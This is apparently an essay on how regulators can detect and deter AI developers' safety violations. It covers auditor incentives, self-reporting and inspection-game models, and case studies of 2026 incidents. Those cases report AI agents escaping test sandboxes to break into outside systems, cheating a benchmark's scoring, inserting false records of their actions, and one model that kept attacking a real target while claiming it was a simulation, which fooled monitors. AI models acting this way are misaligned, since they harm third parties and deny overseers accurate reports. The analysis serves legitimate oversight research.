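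Most of these updates are probably minor, but a small change to a filter or to a model's tools may make the model much easier to misuse. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse automatically when a model or its safeguards change materially. Experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new review. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, because a company's practices and internal processes remain a stable subject for oversight while its models change often.

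### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a capable auditor may have reasons to be lenient with a company. AI evaluators get their money from philanthropy and from developers, usually under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately. Evaluators also need developers' cooperation to test future models, so an evaluator that takes no payment from them may still hesitate to publish harsh findings.

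Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic also decides how freely each evaluator may publish. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish results. METR can publish without permission, although Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data and a few other kinds of information. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

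Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay to be independent of their findings, but they consider this insufficient if the company still chooses whom to hire next time. At AAL-3, they would require the pay to come from a source other than the company, such as an insurer, a fund run by the regulator or a levy on the industry. They note that evidence on these alternatives is limited, though a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested some of them.

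In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) model the extreme case, in which an inspector takes bribes. The inspector monitors pollution from a factory, and they find that raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution. An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. The factory will pay a €10 million fine if the inspector reports it. The inspector would earn a €1 million reward for reporting, and taking a bribe carries an expected penalty of €1 million. If the factory and the inspector split the gain from a bribe equally, the bribe is €6 million, and the inspector keeps €5 million after the expected penalty.

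Suppose the state raises the expected penalty for taking a bribe to €3 million. The inspector now demands €7 million but expects to keep only €4 million. Finding pollution is now less profitable, so the inspector puts less effort into looking for it, and the factory may pollute more.

Mookherjee and Png conclude that society should eliminate bribery. In the example, the state could set both the reward and the expected penalty at €5 million. A bribe would then have to be at least €10 million to tempt the inspector, so the factory could not gain by offering one. The inspector would still earn €5 million for finding pollution, but the factory would pay €10 million instead of €6 million.

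Instead of a bribe, an AI developer could offer its auditor a renewed contract or continued access in return for a dishonest report. A mild penalty for dishonest reports might only make the auditor less keen to look for problems. An agency would need a penalty severe enough to end these bargains, such as revoking the auditor's licence.

Rewards for finding violations create a different problem. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, consider an authority that can see how many offenders an inspector catches, but not how hard the inspector looks or how many offenders there are. In a simple version of their model, the share of firms that break the rules falls steadily as the chance of detection rises. Out of 100 firms:

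| Chance of detection | Firms that offend | Firms that the inspector catches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 |

The authority cannot tell lax monitoring from strict monitoring, because the inspector catches 16 firms either way. The inspector prefers lax monitoring because it takes less work. Detections peak at a 50 percent chance of detection, so no reward for detections can induce the inspector to raise the chance further, and half of the firms keep offending.

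Doubling the fine does not reduce offending in this version. Detections then peak when the chance of detection is 25 percent, and half of the firms still offend. Under other assumptions about what firms gain from offending, a higher fine can increase violations.

These results apply to inspectors who care mainly about money. An inspector who strongly wants to prevent offences will monitor intensively without any reward. Buechel and Muehlheusser find that a bonus for each detection makes such an inspector monitor less, because stricter monitoring leaves fewer offenders to catch. Many AI evaluators work for nonprofits with a safety mission, so paying them for each violation they find could make them monitor less.

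An agency can avoid much of this problem by observing the auditor's work directly, for example by having a second auditor repeat a sample of the checks. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The body would examine the quality of audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

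### Competing verifiers and insurers

Hadfield would go further and create "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private companies to oversee developers. These companies compete to find better methods. In Fortune (2026), she and Andrew Freedman argue for licensed verifiers, pointing out that drug companies do not have the final say on whether their own clinical trial results are good enough.

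Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer could opt into oversight by one of several private bodies authorised by the government. A developer that met the body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that centralised government regulation would adapt too slowly, and that the private bodies should compete on cost, technical standards and methods of verification.

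AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay their verifiers. Competition could then reward the most lenient verifier instead of the best one. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, and the dispute is largely about whether the government would notice lenient verifiers and revoke their licences. Under his plan, a certificate from a lenient verifier would also weaken deterrence by protecting a careless developer from lawsuits.

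Licensed verifiers may not check compliance. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, describes it as a crash test of the product, not an audit of whether the developer kept its commitments. A company could pass such a test even if it had broken its own safety framework.

Public officials could do the most sensitive work instead. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation. Public bodies tended to be more involved where information was sensitive, checks were costly, and the risks were severe or uncertain. It therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals, while private auditors handle governance, security and black-box tests under public oversight.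 A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this. The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the auditing works.

The AI Frontiers essay argues that mandatory liability insurance would be better, because insurers would stand to lose their own money if they misjudged a developer's safety. A blog post from LawAI, a research institute, uses fire insurance to illustrate another advantage. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours. The owner has little reason to pay for that extra protection, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood benefits from it. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

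*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also finds considerable potential in the idea, but concludes that it needs government support, possibly a mandate focused on catastrophic risks. Its author has an email address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though the company did not fund the research. The insurer also helps fund AVERI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

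Like other monitors, insurers struggle to find out what happens inside a company. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see how their customers govern the AI systems they use, or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes that some large insurers, including AIG, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems. An insurance mandate could change who pays for audits and who bears the cost of a bad one, but insurers would still need auditors with deep access.

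### What automation would change

AI systems may eventually make some checks much cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that they will be able to run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models, watch for incidents and write the required reports. But they could not guard a data centre or replace people in tests that require human judgement.

The paper suggests that some AI rules should take effect only once tools can automate compliance at an acceptable cost. In its example, a tool must determine whether a law covers a particular model, for at most $10,000 and with error rates of at most 1 percent. The lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit is 30 times that limit, though the tool's task would be much narrower.

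Cheaper checks favour monitoring over investigation. If the cost of a check in the ten-developer example fell from €2 million to €200,000, monitoring alone would cost €0.67 million a year instead of €6.67 million. Investigating leads about concealment would then save money only if false leads affected fewer than 1 percent of compliant developers a year. The threshold is 10 percent when a check costs €2 million.

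This holds only if the cheap check exposes concealment as reliably as the expensive one. An automated tool that receives only what the company provides probably would not. Suppose it exposes incomplete records and skipped evaluations but not concealment. The agency could then check all ten developers every year for €2 million, and a €20 million fine would be enough to deter skipped evaluations. To deter concealment, the agency would still have to choose between full audits and investigations, and the 10 percent threshold for false leads would still apply. Automation would therefore shift the mix towards monitoring for routine violations, but not for concealment.

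Frequent automated checks could also produce many false leads. Suppose a tool examines every weekly update and wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant ones. If the errors are independent, about 41 percent of compliant developers would trigger at least one false alarm in a year. Ten compliant developers would together trigger about five false alarms a year, and investigating two-thirds of these at €10 million each would cost about €35 million. The agency would need a cheap way to screen alarms before opening investigations.

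*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also suggests that agencies might do fewer inspections of companies that use approved tools properly. A company that gave its tool false records would lose this privilege, but the agency would first have to discover the deception through an occasional full audit or by following up a lead.

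## How suspected violations come to light and are investigated

A developer often knows about its own violations before anybody else does, so an agency can save effort by giving it a reason to report them. The usual incentive is a smaller penalty than the developer would face if it stayed silent and got caught. The reduction has to be large enough to bring in reports, but not so large that the violation becomes profitable.

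### Paying less for a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount should be. In their model, a violator can report itself and pay a fixed charge, r. If it stays silent, the authorities examine it with probability p and make it pay the fine, f. The violator will report itself if

r ≤ p × f

The authorities should therefore set the charge for violators who report themselves equal to the expected penalty for those who don't, or slightly below it. Violators then come forward, and because a violation still costs them about as much as before, the fines deter about as many people.

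In the ten-developer example, concealing a dangerous test result carries a one-in-three chance of a €600 million fine. A developer that reports itself is charged just under the expected fine of €200 million. A developer that would gain €150 million from concealment therefore still complies, while one that would gain €250 million conceals the result and then reports itself. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, the charge could be at most about $333,000 at the same odds.

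The agency saves money because it does not have to examine developers that have confessed. Suppose two of the ten developers gain enough from concealment to go ahead with it. If they confess, an agency that relies on monitoring alone has eight developers left to check, and its annual cost falls from €6.67 million to €5.33 million.

Each confession saves the agency more money when it relies mainly on investigations, because a developer that conceals a violation and doesn't confess then costs it about €3.1 million on average, nearly all of it spent following up leads. Under monitoring alone, the average is €0.67 million. If every developer complies, there are no violations to confess, so the agency saves nothing.

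The discount works only if developers that stay silent risk being caught. If a 3.3 percent chance of a routine check were the only threat, no developer would pay more than €20 million to confess. A developer that gained €200 million from concealment could then report itself and keep most of the money. The charge would also have to fall, to €160 million, if one in five examinations of guilty developers found nothing. Kaplow and Shavell nevertheless find that errors make self-reporting more valuable, because an agency that makes mistakes has to examine silent firms more often, so each confession saves it more work.

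A developer might also confess to a small violation to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell address this by having the authorities examine some of the firms that confess. After a report of a violation with charge r, the probability of an examination should be

(R − r) / (f − r)

where R is the charge for the most serious violation and f is the maximum fine. In the example, the charges are €1 million for incomplete records, €20 million for a skipped evaluation and €200 million for concealment. The agency should examine 33.3 percent of developers that report nothing, 33.2 percent of those that admit to incomplete records and 31 percent of those that admit to a skipped evaluation. It has no need to examine a developer that admits to concealment.

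These rates remove any gain from a partial confession. A developer that concealed a result but admitted only to a skipped evaluation would pay €20 million at once and face a 31 percent chance of paying the other €580 million. Its expected cost would be €200 million, the same as for a full confession.

Self-reporting has other advantages in the model. Violators who report themselves pay a known amount rather than face an uncertain penalty, which matters if they dislike risk. The state can also threaten to imprison violators who stay silent but imprison few people, because the guilty confess. An early confession could also give AI regulators time to have a dangerous system withdrawn. The model leaves out this benefit, which might matter most to them.

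### Violations that the developer has not noticed

Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done, but an AI developer may not. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and the developer's staff learned of it between a week and several months later. A lower penalty for self-reporting cannot lead a company to report a violation it doesn't know about, and the prospect of having to pay a penalty may give it a reason not to look.

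Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a developer's agents have caused a serious, unlawful incident that nobody has noticed. Searching the logs would cost €1 million and reveal any such incident. Without a search, the incident would have a 5 percent chance of being discovered, which would lead to a €600 million fine. If the incident has occurred, the expected penalty without a search is therefore €30 million.

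If the developer searches and finds the incident, it can confess and pay just under €200 million. It can also stay silent, but several engineers now know about the incident and the search has left records. If this raises the chance of detection to one-third, silence also costs €200 million on average. Searching therefore costs about €21 million on average (€1 million for the search plus a 10 percent chance of paying €200 million), while not searching costs €3 million on average.

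Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) describes how a company that is liable for its employees' crimes may police them less, because policing also makes the authorities more likely to catch the company. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), by Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, argues for liability rules that treat a company better if it polices itself and reports what it finds.

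One such rule would lower the charge for incidents that a developer discovers through its own searches. In the example, the developer would search only if the charge were below €20 million. But a developer that had gained €200 million by concealing a result would willingly pay such a charge, so officials would have to establish whether the company had known about the violation all along. A low charge would also give developers less reason to prevent accidents.

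The law could instead require developers to search, and penalise those that don't. The expected penalty would have to exceed €18 million, the amount a developer saves by not searching. With a 3.3 percent chance of a routine check, the fine would have to be €540 million. If the agency checked every developer every year, a fine of just over €18 million would be enough. These checks could be fairly cheap, because an official would only have to find out whether the developer kept its logs and searched them properly. Routine monitoring could therefore lead to more self-reports.

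Requiring developers to report problems is a poor substitute for requiring them to look, because where the reporting deadline runs from discovery, as in California, it never starts for a developer that doesn't look. Companies have other reasons to search, such as protecting their reputation or fixing a security problem before it gets worse. Anthropic, for example, searched its records in July 2026 without an order from a regulator.

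### Whistleblowers, victims and other sources of leads

When a developer doesn't report a violation, the agency depends on other people, who see different kinds of violations. Employees may be the only ones who know that managers skipped an evaluation or concealed its results. They can also say what managers knew and when, which outsiders can rarely see. But they risk their careers by speaking up, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows.

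Victims notice damage to their own systems, though they may not know who caused it. Downstream companies, which build products on another company's model, can tell when they have not received technical information they are entitled to. Journalists seldom witness a violation, but they can publish what employees and officials tell them. Routine testing also produces leads. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident that occurred while it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

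The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has a separate channel for each of three groups. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes them:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it excludes | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches of national law or other EU law, and of the duties on general-purpose models in Articles 53 to 55 | No |
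| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a model developer, or to the provider of an AI system that the Office oversees | Reports from people without such a connection | Yes |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build an AI system on another company's general-purpose model | Matters that belong in the other channels | No |

The general complaints tool excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties most relevant to frontier developers, including risk evaluation, cybersecurity and incident reporting. If a developer's agents broke into a company's servers, the company could therefore not use the tool to complain that the developer had neglected its security duties. It could use the downstream channel only if it also built products on the developer's model. Journalists and academics would have the same difficulty. They could still write to the AI Office, but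 none of the three channels is designed for them.

The rules of each channel also affect how many false leads it produces. A downstream company has to sign its complaint, explain why it qualifies and set out a reasoned case, which should discourage careless accusations, though it might still complain to gain an advantage in a commercial dispute. An anonymous whistleblower has less to lose from a false report, but officials can ask follow-up questions through the tool's secure inbox, so they can screen a tip before opening a full investigation.

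### The Hugging Face breach

Three sets of incidents in 2026 show what investigating a frontier developer requires. In each, AI agents gained access to outside computer systems without permission. The companies and their outside experts focused mostly on what the agents had done, and much less on whether anyone had breached a legal duty.

In the first case, Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, and said that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

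The two companies found the connection by comparing records. On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity that staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Staff found an outside account where the agents had stored files, and on July 20 they discovered Hugging Face credentials among those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its investigators had found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

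OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI describes three:

- On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using an internal software server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
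- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that server. They took it offline and fixed some of its weaknesses, and testing resumed on July 7.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and adds that its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board. A regulator would have learned of these warnings only if OpenAI had passed them on or an official had been inside the company.

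OpenAI investigated for about five weeks with help from outside lawyers and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. The investigators found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also identified the two models involved and traced much of the agents' route. When the report came out, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents.

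METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a narrower outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting on July 29. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test's design had contributed.

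OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. The June 27 alert fell within the dates, but none of the seven questions covered why staff had let the test continue.

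The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They first worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the material might be incomplete, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. They also received a copy of the board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

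To test whether the records were complete, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of activity on the board. The transcripts themselves contained a little over 90 percent of the board's activity, because many had small gaps.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. METR also found that at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' actions, which the agents had inserted in small experiments.

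Some doubts remained about the evidence. Agents had gained administrator access to the server by July 19, and OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages before the copy was made, but it could not rule this out. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch, and METR could not rule out that the agents had given misleading answers.

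Another limitation was that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, other than the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also writes that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. An agency with a legal right to investigate would not depend on such invitations.

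METR had called for broader investigations that also trace the causes of misbehaviour in a model's training. According to The Decoder, it acknowledged that these could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower inquiries could provide basic facts sooner.

### Anthropic's search of its past tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of past cybersecurity tests on July 23, and it stopped all such tests that day after finding signs that models might have reached the internet. By July 24, it had identified three incidents. It notified the victims on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The review covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

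Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environments, found that a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they had no access. In six of the runs, models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of these organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, a model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only through its own review.

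In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of tests with internet access that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for the outside investigation thus exposed a violation before the investigators had started work.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of activities. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

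This result is more reassuring than that of the first search, but it still depends partly on an AI model's judgement. When Anthropic tested some new automated monitors on the incidents, they missed the PyPI case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. The first stage of the large search avoids this weakness because it looks for traces of internet access regardless of what the model wrote, but the second stage may still be vulnerable to it.

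Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were attacking simulated targets. It later tested this account by restarting the models at different points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. In the PyPI case, clearer signs that the target was real did little to change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task, and that its stated beliefs were a poor guide to its behaviour.

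The company could not find a single cause in the models' training, and it had not yet examined the January incident in the same depth. It signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, with an option to extend. METR will be able to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those METR had at OpenAI. METR's November 5 report about Anthropic came from a separate 11-week study of how the company uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

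### The Australian Medicare portal

In the third case, the government agency Services Australia learned from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had entered its systems. In June, the agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't get the figures through the normal route, it found a security flaw in the agency's Medicare Statistics service and used it to read internal files. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing its models' activity, but did not notify the agency until September 10.

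It is unclear how long OpenAI waited, because TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives both July and mid-August as the time of discovery. The delay could have been anywhere from about four weeks to more than two months. OpenAI sent a short email to a public address for reporting security flaws, offering a briefing and supporting evidence "as available". It later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

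The known scope of the problem grew as OpenAI disclosed more. It told Australia that its agents had also accessed a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales and retrieved configuration details and survey statistics from a health reporting system in Victoria. It later disclosed that an agent had obtained information about the structure of a wildfire database. OpenAI said the agents had not accessed individual medical or criminal records in the incidents it had first described.

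Most of what the public knows about the agents' actions comes from OpenAI. An Australian inquiry questioned the company, and documents tabled in parliament helped establish when each side knew about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays and worries in Canberra. Such documents can show how people handled the disclosure, but an outside investigator would have to search OpenAI's own records to determine whether the company found every incident.

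The inquiry also heard that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations in connection with its review, which was costing the company over US$500,000 a day.

### Reporting rates, costs and records

Victims were an unreliable source of leads in these cases. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not, and apparently neither had Services Australia. One in four is a very rough estimate of how often victims notice, and the true rate could be much lower because it leaves out incidents that neither the victim nor the developer has found. With so few reports, the agency in the ten-developer example would need more routine monitoring even if it followed up every lead.

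Even a victim that notices an attack may not provide a usable lead. Hugging Face could describe the intruder's methods but could not identify the developer responsible without OpenAI's records. A regulator that received only the victim's report would have had to ask every developer with sufficiently capable models to search its logs. Leads about concealed test results or skipped evaluations would have to come mainly from employees because, unlike these incidents, such violations have no victims outside the company.

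Judging by these cases, the cost of an investigation also seems to depend heavily on its scope. METR's inquiry took three researchers six days and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. This is a small fraction of the example's €10 million per investigation, but METR did not have to determine whether OpenAI's safeguards or managers had failed. OpenAI's broader review, at more than US$500,000 a day, would cost over $15 million in a month.

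A regulator could make the developer pay for such a search. If the regulator paid only €2 million of a €10 million investigation, it could follow up many more leads on the same budget. The investigation would still cost €10 million, however, and compliant developers would pay the other €8 million whenever a lead turned out to be false. Cheap screening reduces the total cost. Anthropic's first-stage scan eliminated about 98 percent of the 481 million transcripts before the more demanding review began.

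A lack of computing power may limit an agency as much as a lack of money. OpenAI raised METR's limit on the use of its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) per minute so that the researchers could review all the transcripts. An agency without similar capacity would have to ask the developer under investigation to help analyse the evidence, or examine a much smaller sample.

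All three investigations relied on records that the developer had created, stored and searched. Although the companies cooperated, Anthropic's first search missed an incident and OpenAI's first set of transcripts left out much of the relevant activity. A developer that wanted to hide something could supply a narrow selection, and investigators might not notice. METR's method of tracing messages back to transcripts can reveal gaps, but it requires two sets of records covering the same events. In this case, both sets came from OpenAI.

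A developer has less control over records that others hold. Hugging Face's logs helped confirm OpenAI's account because Hugging Face had collected them independently. For violations that leave no trace outside the company, an agency could require developers to keep tamper-evident logs, and could routinely check that they do. Investigators would then have records to examine if a lead arrived months later.

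## Enforcers with a fixed staff and no binding promise to inspect

The ten-developer example assumed that the agency keeps its promise to inspect even though it finds nothing. In practice, a manager with other uses for the money will be tempted to skip the checks, and developers that foresee this will start to violate. The example also assumed that the agency could buy as many checks and investigations as its policy required. Real agencies have a fixed number of trained staff and cannot double it in a month when several serious leads arrive.

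### The inspection game

Economists study enforcement without a binding promise through the inspection game, in which a firm chooses whether to comply and an agency chooses whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. The firm gains g from a violation but pays a fine F if the agency inspects. An inspection costs the agency c, and catching a violation is worth B to it, for example in public credit. For a skipped evaluation, the earlier example has g = 20, F = 600 and c = 2, in millions of euros. Suppose B is 40.

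Neither side can settle on one choice. If the agency never inspected, the developer would violate. The agency would then want to inspect, because an inspection would cost €2 million and catching the violation would be worth €40 million. But if the agency always inspected, the developer would comply, and the agency would then prefer not to inspect. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random between its two options with set probabilities. Each side must be indifferent between those options, since otherwise it would always take the better one.

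The developer is indifferent when its gain equals the expected penalty. If p is the probability of an inspection,

g = p × F, so p = g / F = 20 / 600 = 3.3%

The agency is indifferent when an inspection is worth exactly what it costs. If v is the probability that the developer violates,

v × B = c, so v = c / B = 2 / 40 = 5%

With ten developers, the agency inspects once every three years, and one violation occurs every two years. The agency catches one violation in thirty, or about one every sixty years.

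If an agency could commit to an inspection rate slightly above 3.3 percent, every developer would comply. Without that commitment, the agency inspects about as often, but violations still occur.

Under these formulas, a larger fine does not reduce violations when the agency cannot commit to an inspection rate. If the state doubles F to €1.2 billion, the inspection rate halves to 1.7 percent, and the violation rate stays at 5 percent. At the old inspection rate, the doubled fine would deter everybody, but the agency would then have nothing to find, so it would cut inspections until violating was worthwhile again. Cheaper inspections do reduce violations. If an inspection cost €1 million, the violation rate would fall to 2.5 percent.

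Violations become more common if the agency suffers for inspecting innocent firms. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive a version of the game that includes such a cost. They use it to study how one AI model can check another, but the algebra is the same for an agency. If each inspection of a compliant developer costs the agency a further d, perhaps in complaints from politicians, the violation rate becomes

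v = (c + d) / (B + d)

With d at €2 million, it rises from 5 percent to 9.5 percent.

Investigations raise the same difficulty. Suppose investigating a lead about a concealed test result costs €10 million and catching a violation is again worth €40 million. The agency will investigate a lead only if it is at least 25 percent likely to be true. If every developer complied, every lead would be false, so the agency would investigate none of them and some developers would begin to conceal results. If half of concealments produce a lead and 5 percent of compliant developers are the subject of a false one each year, about 3.2 percent of developers conceal a result in equilibrium. If only 2.5 percent of compliant developers are the subject of a false lead, the share that conceals falls to about 1.6 percent. More accurate leads therefore reduce violations as well as costs when an agency cannot commit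 to investigating.

### Whether larger fines really make no difference

The result holds only if B does not depend on the fine. An agency may value a €1.2 billion case more than a €600 million one, because it keeps part of the money or wins more attention. If B doubles along with F, the violation rate halves to 2.5 percent. But this also gives the agency a reason to pursue cases with large fines, which may not be the ones where the most harm is at stake.

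Larger fines also help where the existing fine is too small to deter violations at the inspection rate the agency's staff can sustain. Suppose the agency can inspect each developer with a probability of at most 2 percent. With a €600 million fine, the expected penalty is only €12 million, so every developer skips the evaluation to gain €20 million. Doubling the fine lowers the inspection rate needed for deterrence to 1.7 percent, which the agency can manage, and the violation rate falls from 100 percent to 5 percent. Doubling the fine again would not lower the violation rate further. But raising a cap on fines as low as California's could make a large difference.

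Another reply is that agencies can commit to inspecting to some extent. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, assume that regulators can bind themselves, on the grounds that governments have powers of taxation, law-making and coercion that private firms lack. A legislature could require an annual check of every developer. An agency that deals with the same ten developers every year may also keep inspecting to protect its reputation.

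A permanent staff can serve as a commitment to inspect. Once an agency has hired and trained inspectors for one job, each additional inspection costs it little. In the formula, c is then close to zero, and so is the violation rate. This works only if managers cannot easily move the inspectors to other work. The number of staff also limits how much the agency can inspect, and the agency cannot change that number quickly.

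### Models of AI regulators

Several models of AI regulation start from the problem that an enforcer who deters violations has none left to catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem in Hadfield's proposed regulatory markets, where licensed private companies oversee developers. It simulates 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can invest in good tests, which catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time in the main scenario, or save the money and catch nobody. Companies know which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to take safety precautions. Both regulators and companies tend to copy the highest earners in their own group.

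Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay these regulators. One is a bounty, paid only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. It fails because companies behave safely under a regulator with good tests, so that regulator earns no bounties and cannot recover its costs. Regulators learn to stop investing in good tests, and companies go back to unsafe practices.

Under the alternative, called a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. A regulator with good tests can earn the payment by deterring companies from being unsafe, even if it never catches one. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of good tests, and by more than a third if careless regulators would still catch half of unsafe companies.

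In the simulation, vigilant incentives do not completely eliminate unsafe behaviour. Once companies act safely whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator still earns the payment and saves the cost of the tests. More regulators then become careless, and some companies return to unsafe practices. The scheme also depends on the government finding out what a regulator missed, so Bova and colleagues want the government to monitor AI companies independently. The government is then also tempted to stop checking when all seems well.

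Bova and colleagues also find that regulatory markets balance safety against speed better than direct government regulation. Their model assumes that a government regulator always uses good tests, so the commitment problem does not arise. The government regulator deters more unsafe behaviour than the market does, but it also slows companies down in some cases where taking the risk would be better for society, by the model's measure of welfare. Private regulators tend not to invest in those cases, because they could not earn the payment. The market's advantage matters much less when AI accidents would do great harm to people outside the companies, since slowing companies down is then rarely a mistake.

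*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds the people who use AI systems. Users decide whether to adopt a system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In the basic model, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing, so they never enforce, however severe the punishment for developers. People then adopt unsafe AI if it is still useful, but not if it does more harm than good.

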